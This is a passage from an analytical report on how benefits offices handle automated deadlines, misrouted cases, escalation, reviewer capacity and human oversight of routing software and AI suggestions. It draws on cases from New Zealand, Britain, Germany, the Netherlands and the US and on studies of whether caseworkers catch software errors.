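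The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) allows some payments to continue when a person misses an annual review and the rest of their assistance stops. These include childcare assistance, the child disability allowance and benefits for people raising orphans. The Act does not protect support for the adult's own living costs, and a parent with no income will find it hard to shield the children from that loss.

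### Restarting under a cap

HMRC began again in March 2026 and now gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends anything, then waits a further month before deciding whether to end the claim. Staff check payroll records first, and the travel data include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. Families no longer need letters from a school or a doctor, and since April they have been able to send their evidence online.

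HMRC also limited new enquiries to 50 a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff telephoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters. In the second half of April, HMRC raised the limit to 100.

A weekly cap on new enquiries limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. In the twelve weeks up to mid-October 2025, HMRC opened about 18,000 enquiries. With a cap of 50 a week, it would have opened 600. In the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240, more than in the whole ten-month pilot. The drawback is that a small caseload contains fewer examples of any given fault. About 20 of those 600 enquiries would have gone to Northern Ireland, nearly all of them to eligible families. Those 20 would be enough to show a pattern, but only if someone sorted the results by region.

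An office should raise its cap only after it has decided most of the cases it opened under the old one. HMRC seems to have moved faster. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, so the weekly number must have risen well above 100, but it had closed only about 650. Marks points out that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. This may be a real improvement, but five in six cases were still open, and similar early figures misled people the previous winter.

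Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million originally forecast. One proposal to make up the difference is to search a longer period of travel, which HMRC did by accident in 2025. This time HMRC plans to exclude absences that ended before the family's award began, and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same absence. Both safeguards are sensible. A wider search is also a reason to go back to a low cap, because the results so far come from a different selection of families.

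### When the office misses the deadline

HMRC's new default is to continue payment for a month, then stop it if the claimant has not replied. In New Zealand in 2026, a deadline of this kind ran out because the office was slow.

Since 2 March, the country's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) has had to review certain benefits every 52 weeks. It must give people at least 20 working days' notice. According to MSD's design document, *Mandatory Reviews*, a payment "automatically stops at review date" if the person does not respond. If they report no change, the payment generally continues automatically. If they report a change, a staff member has to deal with it.

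MSD expected about a third of people to report a change, but around 80 per cent did. At the planned 330,000 reviews a year, staff would have to process 264,000 replies instead of 110,000. Only about 46 per cent of people replied online, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, and paper forms took longer. Replies piled up unread while the timer kept running, and payments stopped for people who had done everything MSD asked.

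MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that the backlog affected 2,460 people on main benefits, with average arrears of NZ$390, and 11,990 on supplementary payments, with average arrears of NZ$140. Some people are in both groups, and some got their payments back before the next payday. MSD apologised and repaid the arrears, but it paid no compensation because the law does not authorise any, as Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* explains. People who had borrowed money or missed a bill therefore bore that cost themselves.

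A drafting mistake in the same law stopped winter energy payments to another 16,270 pensioners and veterans. An employee queried this on 30 April, two days after the payments began, but senior leaders did not hear of it until 13 August.

On a plain reading, the Act did not authorise the backlog suspensions. It requires MSD to suspend a person who "fails to comply", and these people had complied. In the process model's terms, the system could not observe compliance, because the timer could respond only to what staff had processed. An unread reply therefore had the same effect as no reply.

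MSD had reason to know this. In May 2025, more than nine months before the reviews began, a member of the public asked whether MSD checked for returned forms before sending suspension letters. MSD (2025) acknowledged the following month that it had no system for tracking returned forms and no official advice on how to prevent a suspension when someone had already returned the form.

The Act made the problem worse by setting the deadline for a person's reply just before the date by which MSD must finish the review, so someone who replies on the last permitted day leaves MSD no time to read the form. The Act excuses MSD from a review if an automated system is disrupted, but not if MSD is short of staff.

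This kind of failure can happen without software. In *Inside Sassa's grant review*, Metelerkamp (2026) describes a mother in Polokwane. In April, South Africa's social security agency told her that her three children's grants were due for review. She handed in her documents at the office, but the agency suspended all three grants in July. When Metelerkamp met her, she had been queuing since 6.30 in the morning at an office whose computers were down all day.

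An office may stop a payment over a missed deadline only if the claimant, rather than the office, missed it. Applying this rule requires two time limits. The first applies to the claimant and stops running on the day a reply arrives by any channel, even if nobody has read it. The second then starts for the office, and if it expires, the payment continues and the case goes to someone more senior. Before any suspension, staff or software must check for unopened post, unprocessed uploads and notes of visits. If they cannot complete that check, the office must keep paying.

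Someone could abuse this rule by sending in a blank form to keep receiving payments. The office can return an incomplete reply with a new, short deadline, and it has an incentive to do so quickly because the rule makes it pay for its own delays. This is the best practical argument for the rule. In New Zealand, the backlog cost the ministry little at first because every unread form reduced what it paid out.

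Britain is introducing a similar timer for Universal Credit. According to Homeless Link's *Universal Credit automated claimant reviews*, claimants will have to confirm or update their details online, and the DWP may suspend their payments and close their claims if they do not. Claimants will get reminders, but these will not help people whose updates are waiting for a caseworker.

The invented benefits office already limits investigations to 10 working days, and this limit becomes its second clock. Many of its cases are new applications, however, so there is no payment to continue. An applicant who waits in investigation is as short of money as someone whose payment has stopped. The equivalent default is a provisional payment from day 11, and the same break-even rule applies. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants under investigation proved ineligible, the threshold would be 0.43, and the office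 should withhold provisional payment only if a longer wait did less than 43p of harm for every pound it stood to lose.

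## Handing over and re-routing a wrongly assigned case

A provisional payment from day 11 keeps an applicant solvent but leaves her application in the wrong queue. In the hypothetical benefits office, 300 applications a month are first sent to the wrong place, 200 of them to investigation. Someone has to notice each one, take it over and finish it, and two teams may disagree about who is responsible. Public bodies handled misdirected applications long before they automated routing, and some of their rules set time limits that the laws on automated decisions lack.

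### Who may flag a case

The router, any member of staff who opens the file and the applicant can all flag a case, because each may have information the others lack. The router can detect that a payroll figure is missing or that two queues scored almost the same. An investigator can read an explanation on the form. The applicant may be the only one who knows that the unexplained £900 in her account was a loan from her sister.

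An applicant's flag is most useful before the decision, and German tax law provides for this. Tax offices may leave an assessment entirely to software only if nothing in the case calls for an official. A return that software could assess alone must therefore include a field where taxpayers can give reasons for human handling. Under sections 150 and 155 of the Fiscal Code, in the English translation published by the legal database juris, any entry in that field is a reason for an official to process the case. The software only has to detect that the field is not empty, which is much easier to get right than interpreting the entry.

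The Code also treats data reported by third parties as the taxpayer's own unless the taxpayer contradicts them in the return, so taxpayers can dispute a data match before it does any harm. Other German offices would have to write such a field into their own rules, because German statutes define full automation in different ways, according to *Germany* (2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions.

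The field takes up staff time. If one in twenty of the invented office's 6,000 automatic approvals a month came with an entry, caseworkers would handle 300 more applications, a tenth more than they do now. The two sections also set no deadline for the official, so an office that copies the field has to add one.

Staff should be required, not just allowed, to flag wrongly assigned cases. At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), software assigns most new applications to individual examiners by comparing subject codes with each examiner's field and considering their current caseload. The USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* (2022) requires examiners who think the codes are wrong to challenge them and explain each proposed change. Examiners who can tell that an application is misplaced but don't know where it belongs consult a supervisor or a classification expert. The invented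 office should offer staff similar help, since an investigator may see at once that a case is not fraud without knowing which team deals with student income.

If written reasons for a handover take a long time to write, investigators will keep cases they should pass on, which is also the risk in the Avola scenario. The invented office therefore asks for only one sentence.

### Who owns the case, and what stops

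A flagged case needs exactly one owner at all times. The investigator keeps it until a named caseworker has it, who then does everything, including asking for missing papers. A Munich court applied this principle to German rehabilitation benefits in a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2022). Once an agency has forwarded an application, the receiving agency alone is responsible for it, and the first agency may not tell the person to apply again.

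A good handover can save the person a step. Under the instructions of Hamburg's jobcentre, team.arbeit.hamburg (2023), when someone contacts the wrong branch, staff in some situations record the household's details and book an appointment at the right one. In others, they forward the request by encrypted email the same day.

The applicant must also keep her original filing date. Suppose a benefit pays £90 a week from the date of the claim. If the office dated the claim from the day it reached the right queue, three weeks in the wrong one would cost her £270.

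Section 16 of the first book of Germany's Social Code requires every benefits agency and municipality to accept applications for social benefits, even those it does not handle, and to forward them without delay. For benefits that depend on an application, the application counts as filed on the day it reached the wrong office. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *§ 16 SGB I Antragstellung* (2019), which instructs staff at the federal employment agency, applies that date to every deadline. Slow forwarding can lead to a claim for damages.

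The Dutch duty to forward goes back to a bill of 1988–89, available on Overheid.nl. It required a public body to forward any document that was evidently another body's business and to tell the sender at the same time. Other provisions govern the filing date, so a designer who copied only the duty to forward would leave that date unprotected.

Later Dutch guidance, Digitale Overheid's *Handreiking Wmebv* (2023), covers wrong addresses inside an organisation as well as outside it. A public body must normally forward the message or let the sender correct the mistake. The guidance makes an exception for digital messages sent through a channel the body has not designated, because their format may work with only one automated process. An office could create the same obstacle for itself by storing investigation files in a system that caseworkers cannot open.

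While a case is being transferred, the invented office suspends every step that could hurt the applicant, such as demands for evidence, penalties, refusals, and closure over an unanswered letter. It also blocks the router from assigning the case again, because the router would apply the same rule to the same data and send it back. Payment continues under the safe default. The 10-day limit on investigations also keeps running, so that staff can't use a transfer to gain time.

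The caseworker also has to understand what the investigator has concluded. Pääkkönen argues in *Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems* that rigid software becomes a problem when the work around it is badly coordinated. One example, from Virginia Eubanks's research on homeless services in Los Angeles, is software that gave each applicant a risk score. In some parts of the city, a high score more or less guaranteed an apartment, while in others staff took it as a sign that the person could not live independently and refused housing. The word "cleared" on a transferred file could cause similar confusion, so the investigator should write a full sentence, such as "Payslips explain the income gap, but nobody has checked the rent."

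### Stopping a case from bouncing

A weakness of Germany's general duty to forward applications is that nothing limits how many times an application can be moved. If the first office picks the wrong destination, the second must forward it again.

The legislature wrote a stricter rule for rehabilitation benefits, which help people with disabilities work and take part in society. Several agencies may be responsible for these benefits. According to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *§ 14 SGB IX Leistender Rehabilitationsträger* (2023), the first agency has two weeks from receiving a complete application to decide whether it is responsible. If it is not responsible, it forwards the application at once, with written reasons, and informs the applicant. If it misses the deadline, it must keep the case.

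The second agency normally has to keep the application even if the first agency was wrong to send it there. It has three weeks to establish what the applicant needs, or two weeks from receiving an expert report if it requires one. It may have to provide benefits that are legally another agency's responsibility, and can then reclaim the cost. The applicant does not have to wait for the agencies to settle any dispute over who pays.

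The second agency can pass the case on only if the next agency agrees. The deadline keeps running while the agencies negotiate, and failure to answer in time does not count as agreement. An agency transferring a case must also give reasons showing that it actually checked which agency is responsible. Without those reasons the transfer does not count, which makes it harder for an agency to get rid of difficult cases as soon as they arrive.

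Some cases belong partly in one place and partly in another. Under the next section of the same law, which the Bundesagentur für Arbeit also explains to its staff, the lead agency can pass on a separate part of the case, or keep the whole case and ask another agency for its findings. Those findings are binding if they arrive within the time limit, normally two weeks. In the invented office, a caseworker with an application that shows an innocent gap in wages and a suspicious rent agreement could keep the file and ask an investigator about the rent.

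The invented office adopts most of the German rule. Investigators can transfer a case once without anyone's consent, and after that it moves only if the next team agrees or a manager orders it. A German agency that misses the deadline must keep the case, which means work and expense. The office cannot adopt this penalty, because keeping an honest applicant under investigation is the harm that the transfer should end. Instead, a missed deadline moves the case out of investigation unless an investigator with a real doubt has written it down.

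A fraudulent application could escape in this way if investigators were busy. The caseworker can therefore make a new referral at any time, but must name evidence that was not already in the file.

### An escalation ladder with time limits

A US patent examiner who wants to transfer a design application emails a full explanation to the examiner who should receive it. If they disagree, the question goes to their supervisors, and if the supervisors disagree, a designated contact for assigning cases makes the final decision. For re-examinations of existing patents, the receiving unit's supervisor must consent to the transfer and a director resolves conflicts, according to the USPTO.

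Staff can carry out such procedures with a paper form. At the USPTO, they stapled the *Application Transfer Request* (2002) to the front of a file. It had space for one unit's reason for requesting the transfer, the other unit's reply and, if they could not agree, referral to a dispute panel.

The current procedures name a final decision-maker but set no limits in days. A few weeks of argument between examiners is usually tolerable for a patent applicant, but not for someone waiting for rent money. The invented office therefore sets a time limit for every step.

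| Rung | Who acts | Time limit | If nothing happens in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investigator transfers the flagged case or writes down why it should stay | 2 working days | Case moves to a caseworker |
| 2 | Caseworker starts work or asks another team to take the case | 1 working day | Caseworker keeps the case |
| 3 | Heads of the two teams settle any disagreement | 1 working day | Dispute goes to the office manager |
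| 4 | Office manager makes a final decision | 1 working day | Caseworker keeps or receives the case |

A dispute that goes through every level of escalation takes five working days. The office manager makes the final decision because the casework manager and the head of investigations each have an interest in limiting their own workload. A senior caseworker reviews the case on day 11 whatever level the dispute has reached, even if someone flagged the case late, such as on its eighth day in investigation.

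### What the person is told

Dutch ministries have a template for telling people that an office has forwarded their request for government information, KCBR's *Bericht aan verzoeker van doorzending* (2024). It explains what the office has forwarded and why, who will now handle it and whom to contact with questions. A companion letter, KCBR's *Doorzending van een bezwaarschrift aan het bevoegde bestuursorgaan* (2024), goes to the body that receives a misdirected objection. It gives the date the objection first arrived and confirms that the sender knows about the transfer.

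In its letter, the invented office also tells the applicant that the filing date has not changed, that nothing needs to be sent again, and on what date it will decide the case. If an investigator has already demanded evidence, the office states whether that demand still applies. Otherwise the applicant may spend a week collecting bank statements that are no longer needed.

Investigators may object that fraudsters could learn from such letters how the router selects cases. To prevent this, the letter can name the new team but omit the rule that triggered the referral. If the case moves before anyone has contacted the applicant, a short note in her online account is enough, since a formal letter about a fraud team she had never heard from would only alarm her.

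### What one reviewer can check

The office could also have a reviewer check the applications routed with the lowest confidence, to catch misrouted ones before they reach a queue. In the table, which uses invented figures, a review takes 20 minutes and a reviewer has 120 hours a month for this, enough for 360 cases.

| Least certain cases reviewed | Misroutes caught, out of 300 | Yield of the latest batch | Staff time per misroute caught in that batch | Reviewers needed |
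|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 150 in 500 (30%) | 1.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 210 | 60 in 500 (12%) | 2.8 hours | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 240 | 30 in 1,000 (3%) | 11.1 hours | 5.6 |

Reviewing 1,000 cases instead of 500 catches 40 per cent more misroutes. Reviewing 2,000 catches only 14 per cent more than reviewing 1,000, and each additional misroute takes ten times as much staff time to find as one in the first 500 cases. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every misrouted case, which is optimistic.

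Suppose the office sends 500 cases a month to a single reviewer, and each check takes 20 minutes. The backlog grows by 140 cases a month, reaching 840 after six months and 1,680 after a year. By then a new case would wait more than four and a half months to be checked.

Delays begin much sooner than one would expect from the monthly totals. In a month with 20 working days, 25 cases arrive each day and the reviewer finishes 18. A new case waits more than two working days by the second week and more than ten by the sixth. The review would then delay applicants for longer than the office allows for an investigation.

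The office needs a second reviewer or a cap on the number of cases sent to review. Two reviewers could handle 720 cases, which leaves some slack for holidays and busy weeks. With only one reviewer, the office should send the 360 least certain cases to review and the other 140 directly to caseworkers, whose load would rise by less than 5 per cent. The reviewer would catch about 108 misroutes if errors were spread evenly through the 500 cases, and more if they were concentrated among the least certain.

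Early review also affects the casework manager's alarm, which goes off when investigators send back fewer than 100 cases a month. If reviewers check 1,000 cases and catch 70 per cent of the misroutes bound for each queue, only 60 of the usual 200 misrouted cases will reach investigation. The alarm would go off every month even if investigators returned all 60, so the manager has to lower the threshold when the review begins.

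### Why confident errors get through

Even with almost six reviewers, the office would miss 60 misrouted applications. These are among the 8,000 with the router's highest confidence scores, of which only one in 133 is misrouted. Reviewers would have to check that group for about 44 hours to find one.

Confidence scores miss these errors because they come from the same rules and data as the routing. A score can show that an application lies near the border between two queues, but not that the border is in the wrong place. Because the router treats an income gap as a sign of concealment, a bigger gap raises the score, and the honest claimant in the Robodebt example would have looked like a very clear case.

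A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement often goes with accuracy, but a model that misinterprets the question can give the same wrong answer every time.

The office can't rely on the router's own flags. The applicant's free-text field, the investigator's reading of the form and the auditor's monthly sample of automatic approvals can catch mistakes regardless of how confident the router is.

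### Letting the backlog set the threshold

Computer scientists call the choice between answering a case automatically and leaving it to a person "learning to defer". Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue to this problem. In their model, referring a case has two costs, the review itself and the extra congestion it causes for later cases. The best policy is to refer a case when:

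**chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review + cost of added congestion**

Suppose an uncorrected misroute does £100 of harm and a review costs £10. With an empty queue, the office should refer any case with more than a 10 per cent chance of being misrouted. The first 500 cases in the table, with an average chance of 30 per cent, qualify, and so do the next 500, at 12 per cent. If the queue is long enough that adding one more case causes £15 of delay to others, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and only the first 500 qualify. The last batch, at 3 per cent, is below both thresholds.

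The rule uses a small staff well, but it makes an applicant's chance of a check depend on how many other people applied that month. Two identical applications could get different treatment because one arrived in a quiet June and the other in a busy January. That may be acceptable in customer support, but it is hard to defend in a benefits office. The office could instead fix a maximum threshold and bring in more reviewers when the formula gives a higher one.

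Saketos and colleagues also address the lack of feedback on whether the software's answer was right when a system accepts it. A few early successes can make the software's answers at one confidence level look more reliable than they are. The system then stops referring cases at that level, so it no longer gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Their algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the software's accuracy at each confidence level. The estimate starts at zero and rises as reviews come in. Over a run of 10,000 cases, a level with 20 correct answers in 20 reviews is treated as 56 per cent accurate, and one with 100 in 100 as 89 per cent. With the £10 review and an empty queue, the office would still check cases at that level after 100 correct answers in 100 reviews. A new system therefore refers many cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates.

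Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra loss from learning grows, in the worst case, roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the extra loss per case falls. They also tested the algorithm on mathematics and medical questions. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue did not help when experts finished each review before the next question arrived, but was essential when they were slower.

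The model assumes that experts are always right and that the software's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Neither assumption would hold in a benefits office. If a new law made the router's most confident decisions less reliable, the algorithm might already have stopped referring those cases to experts, so it would not detect the change. The office should restart the pessimistic estimate whenever the law, the forms or the data change.

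Other researchers have relaxed the assumption of an ideal reviewer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats human performance as changing with accumulated workload, and keeps the share of cases referred to people between an upper and a lower limit. The lower limit could also help the invented office by keeping some checks going when the router seems reliable. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns who is good at which kind of case while staying within each person's long-run capacity. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed to train such a system, which saves money before launch but does not reduce the daily queue.

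### A specialist unit or the receiving team

The team that should have received a case can correct the routing error, or the office can set up a small unit for misrouted cases. That team is usually faster, because the caseworker who accepts the file can also decide it. A separate unit adds another step where the case can wait. If all 300 misrouted applications went through a one-person unit at 20 minutes each, they would take 100 of its 120 hours. That is just manageable, but a two-week holiday would leave about 150 people waiting.

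A specialist is better at noticing patterns. If the router misreads payslips from one large employer, 20 caseworkers may each correct one application without seeing the common cause, but a specialist who handles all 20 would see that the router is at fault. A specialist also has less reason to turn cases away than a busy receiving team, which can reduce its workload by insisting that a case belongs elsewhere.

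Existing procedures combine the two approaches. Any team in Germany's employment agency that receives a rehabilitation application must pass it immediately to the specialist rehabilitation team so that the agency can meet its legal deadlines. Design examiners at the USPTO accept transfers directly, and the central contact handles disputes and applications that may not be for a design. For most other patent applications, managers review the examiner's challenge. If they correct the codes before substantive examination begins, the software may route the application again. Neither agency's instructions include figures on whether specialists or receiving teams correct more errors.

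The invented office should let the receiving caseworkers correct ordinary cases and give disputed ones to its reviewer, who prepares them for the team heads. The reviewer should also get a copy of the one-sentence reason for every transfer and read the collected reasons once a week. Even if all 300 misrouted applications produced a transfer, reading the reasons at a minute each would take five hours a month. In the same time the reviewer could do 15 more reviews, but at the last batch's yield of 3 per cent, these would probably find no misrouted cases.

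## Whether human reviewers catch the error

The figures for early review in the invented office hold only if the reviewer recognises every misrouted case. If the reviewer missed four in ten, checking the 500 least certain applications would catch 90 misroutes a month instead of 150, and each would take almost two hours of staff time to find. The share of errors people miss depends on the task, and in some recent experiments it was discouragingly high.

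### A test with 125 caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, run in Los Angeles between May and July 2025, of 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of food stamps, such as whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance and set their overall accuracy at ten levels from 53 to 100 per cent, so the results don't depend on how good any particular chatbot was.

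The control group got 49 per cent right, on questions where guessing would score 20 to 25 per cent. Scores were 8 percentage points higher with suggestions that were 53 to 73 per cent accurate, 24 points higher with those that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate, and 27 points higher with those that were 96 to 100 per cent accurate. Even the people given the most accurate suggestions got almost a quarter of the answers wrong, so they must have rejected many correct suggestions.

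Wrong suggestions matter more for a fallback procedure. The researchers had plausible wrong suggestions for 35 questions, and the table shows how often caseworkers answered those questions correctly. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often a chatbot must be right for caseworkers to do better with it than without it.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of chatbot |
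|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All (35) | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 60 per cent, which the researchers round to two thirds. Many people who could have answered correctly by themselves evidently accepted the wrong suggestion. This group had only four questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy at the other two difficulty levels. The break-even column suggests that a mediocre chatbot helps staff with questions they can't answer but makes them less accurate on those they can.

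The caseworkers could not tell how accurate the chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

Because the researchers assigned the suggestions at random and experts had verified the answers, the test is good evidence that a plausible wrong suggestion can lead caseworkers to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. It can't show how often an official with a case file open would let a wrong decision stand. These caseworkers advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes, while the officials who decide food stamp claims have more training in that programme. The caseworkers had no file, the researchers asked them not to look anything up, and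 no family's income depended on their answers. More than a third failed an attention check. The researchers also picked the most plausible wrong suggestion they could find for each question, so everyday errors may be easier to spot. On the other hand, the participants did not have the backlog that officials often face.

Caseworkers can also stop using a chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a real one tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. A reviewer in the hypothetical office can't ignore the router this way, because it has already put the case in a queue.

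### A hotline with faulty risk scores

An older study of real decisions reached a more hopeful conclusion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used hundreds of items from its records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families.

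*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault as a natural experiment, comparing the score staff saw with the one the tool should have shown for 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66 per cent of flagged cases, but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that staff had good reason to investigate.

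The same researchers were more cautious in a re-analysis two years later (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). It includes nearly 2,000 cases that should have had a flag but didn't, and staff investigated these as often as the flagged ones. Mistaken flags are the closest parallel to an honest applicant in a fraud queue, but the re-analysis includes only 41 cases with one. Staff may have investigated those cases more often than they should have, perhaps because closing a case took a supervisor's approval. With so few cases, neither this finding nor the earlier gap between 66 and 57 per cent is reliable.

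The fault also depended partly on the characteristics of the case, so families whose scores were too low may have been visibly at higher risk, whatever the screen showed. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Only 10 per cent of scores were off by more than five points, whereas a suggestion in Los Angeles was either right or wrong.

### Why the results differ

The hotline staff had more to check the software against than the caseworkers in Los Angeles, who had only a short description of the client and their own memory. The hotline staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information when the tool read it as zero.

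De-Arteaga and colleagues add that many of the hotline staff had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not tell whether people hired later would do as well. An office that has used a router for ten years may employ hardly anyone who has ever sorted applications by hand, so its training should include some sorting without the router.

The scoring tool also gave staff only a number, while the chatbot gave a worded answer that could sound convincing. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing staff the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. If the invented office tells its reviewers why the router chose a queue, it should link to the payslip and not just summarise it.

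These explanations are plausible, but neither study varied access to records, training or presentation separately. A newer experiment suggests that access to the evidence is not enough. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked more than 1,300 teachers to review student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as a person's or AI's. The teachers had the student's work in front of them, just as an investigator has the applicant's form, but they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought AI had given it, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

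### Trials with officials

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for officials who decide unemployment claims and tested it in a trial in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to write follow-up questions to one or both of them, and the tool drafts these questions. Eight officials worked on past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 drafts. Six senior and quality assurance staff then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

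All eight officials called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Officials saved time on writing but spent it on editing, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. An office relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the tool worked. The model was small because claimants' data could not leave the state's own systems, and it is far behind those available in late 2026. A better model might need less editing, but officials would still have to read its drafts.

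The officials used 22 per cent of the tool's drafts unchanged, discarded about 1 per cent and edited the rest. The reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the originals. This is encouraging, but weak evidence about whether officials catch errors. The tool made no decisions, the researchers planted no mistakes, and a poor question is easier to fix than a wrong conclusion about someone's honesty. The officials also had no backlog to clear.

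Larger trials show that risk scores can improve officials' decisions overall. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes an experiment with 4,681 cases in which child protection workers were given a risk score while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers' notes suggest that the score led them to pay attention to information it did not cover. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see a score directed more services and foster care to the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer new reports of maltreatment followed.

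These two trials are a good argument against hiding every score from staff. But they measured the effect of mostly informative scores, and a tool can improve the average decision even when staff miss most of its mistakes.

### The reviewer's task in the invented office

Much of the advice on human oversight comes from consultation rather than trials. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), for example, drew on a workshop with advocates, officials, and legal and technical experts. The invented office adopts four rules for its reviewers, some better supported by evidence than others.

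**The reviewer reads the file before seeing the router's choice.** Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, have worked in a similar way. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of child maltreatment. For some reports, chosen at random, the team could look up a risk score after its first discussion. The researchers found that only two decisions changed as a result. Teams welcomed scores that matched their own view, ignored those in the middle and explained away the rest. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 out of 20, reasoning that the concerns were old and colleagues had already looked into them.

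Reading the case before seeing the score may therefore protect reviewers from a wrong score, but also make them dismiss a right one. The study can't show that the order was responsible, because no team saw the score first. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in other settings that asked people for their own decision before showing them a recommendation, with mixed results. Nobody has shown that requiring reviewers to decide first catches more errors in benefits work.

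In the invented office, the reviewer records which queue an application belongs in before seeing where the router sent it. If the two differ, the reviewer checks again for a fact that would justify the router's choice, and moves the case if there is none. Investigators can't work this way, because they know the router flagged every case they receive as suspicious. The DWP avoids this problem by mixing control cases into its referrals. Doing the same in the invented office would put more honest applicants under investigation, so the office relies on a reviewer outside the investigation team instead. According to Allegheny County (2024), the staff who carry out an investigation there never see the hotline score, although they know that a colleague thought the case worth investigating.

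**The reviewer can change the result without approval.** None of these studies compared reviewers who could do this with reviewers who could not. The case for giving reviewers this power is mostly logical, since a reviewer who can only recommend a transfer cannot correct the error alone. The hotline offers slight support, because the tool may have swayed staff there, who needed a supervisor's permission to disagree with it.

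**The reviewer has enough time.** De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research, some of it on pilots, that found time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on software. None of the casework studies varied the time allowed. Teams in Douglas County averaged 12 minutes per report, but individual reports took from 1 to 40 minutes. The invented office's 20 minutes should likewise be an average for planning staffing, and managers should not enforce it case by case.

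**The reviewer justifies agreement as well as disagreement.** This rule is supported only by argument. It is meant to remove any incentive the Avola caseworkers may have to agree with the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which people who were accountable to others relied less blindly on automation, but the study did not test written reasons in a benefits office.

Writing reasons for 360 cases a month would take 12 hours at two minutes each, a tenth of one reviewer's time. Reviewers would also soon start repeating a stock phrase. The office therefore asks them to name the document that supports their choice of queue, such as "March payslip shows £400 missing from the form", which an auditor can check in a minute.

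### Planted errors

An office that adopts these rules still has to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Counting overrides won't show this on its own, because a high count may reflect good judgement, prejudice or a bad router. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Reviewers may also override least often when the recommendations are worst. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

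An office can test whether reviewers catch routing errors by planting cases whose correct route it already knows. For example, it invents an applicant, writes a file in which a payslip explains an income gap, and records that the router sent the case to investigation. The reviewer should move the case out of investigation. The test set must also include correctly routed cases, because otherwise a reviewer who moved everything would get a perfect score. Someone has to remove the invented applicants before they trigger a payment or appear in the monthly statistics.

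Staff should not know which files are planted or when, as in the tests before launch. In the Colorado trial, reviewers preferred the questions that officials wrote without the tool to those originally sent for the same claims, by 56 per cent to 26. The officials may have been more careful because they were in a study, but they may also have been more skilled or less rushed than their colleagues. A test announced for a particular week would mainly measure how well people work in that week.

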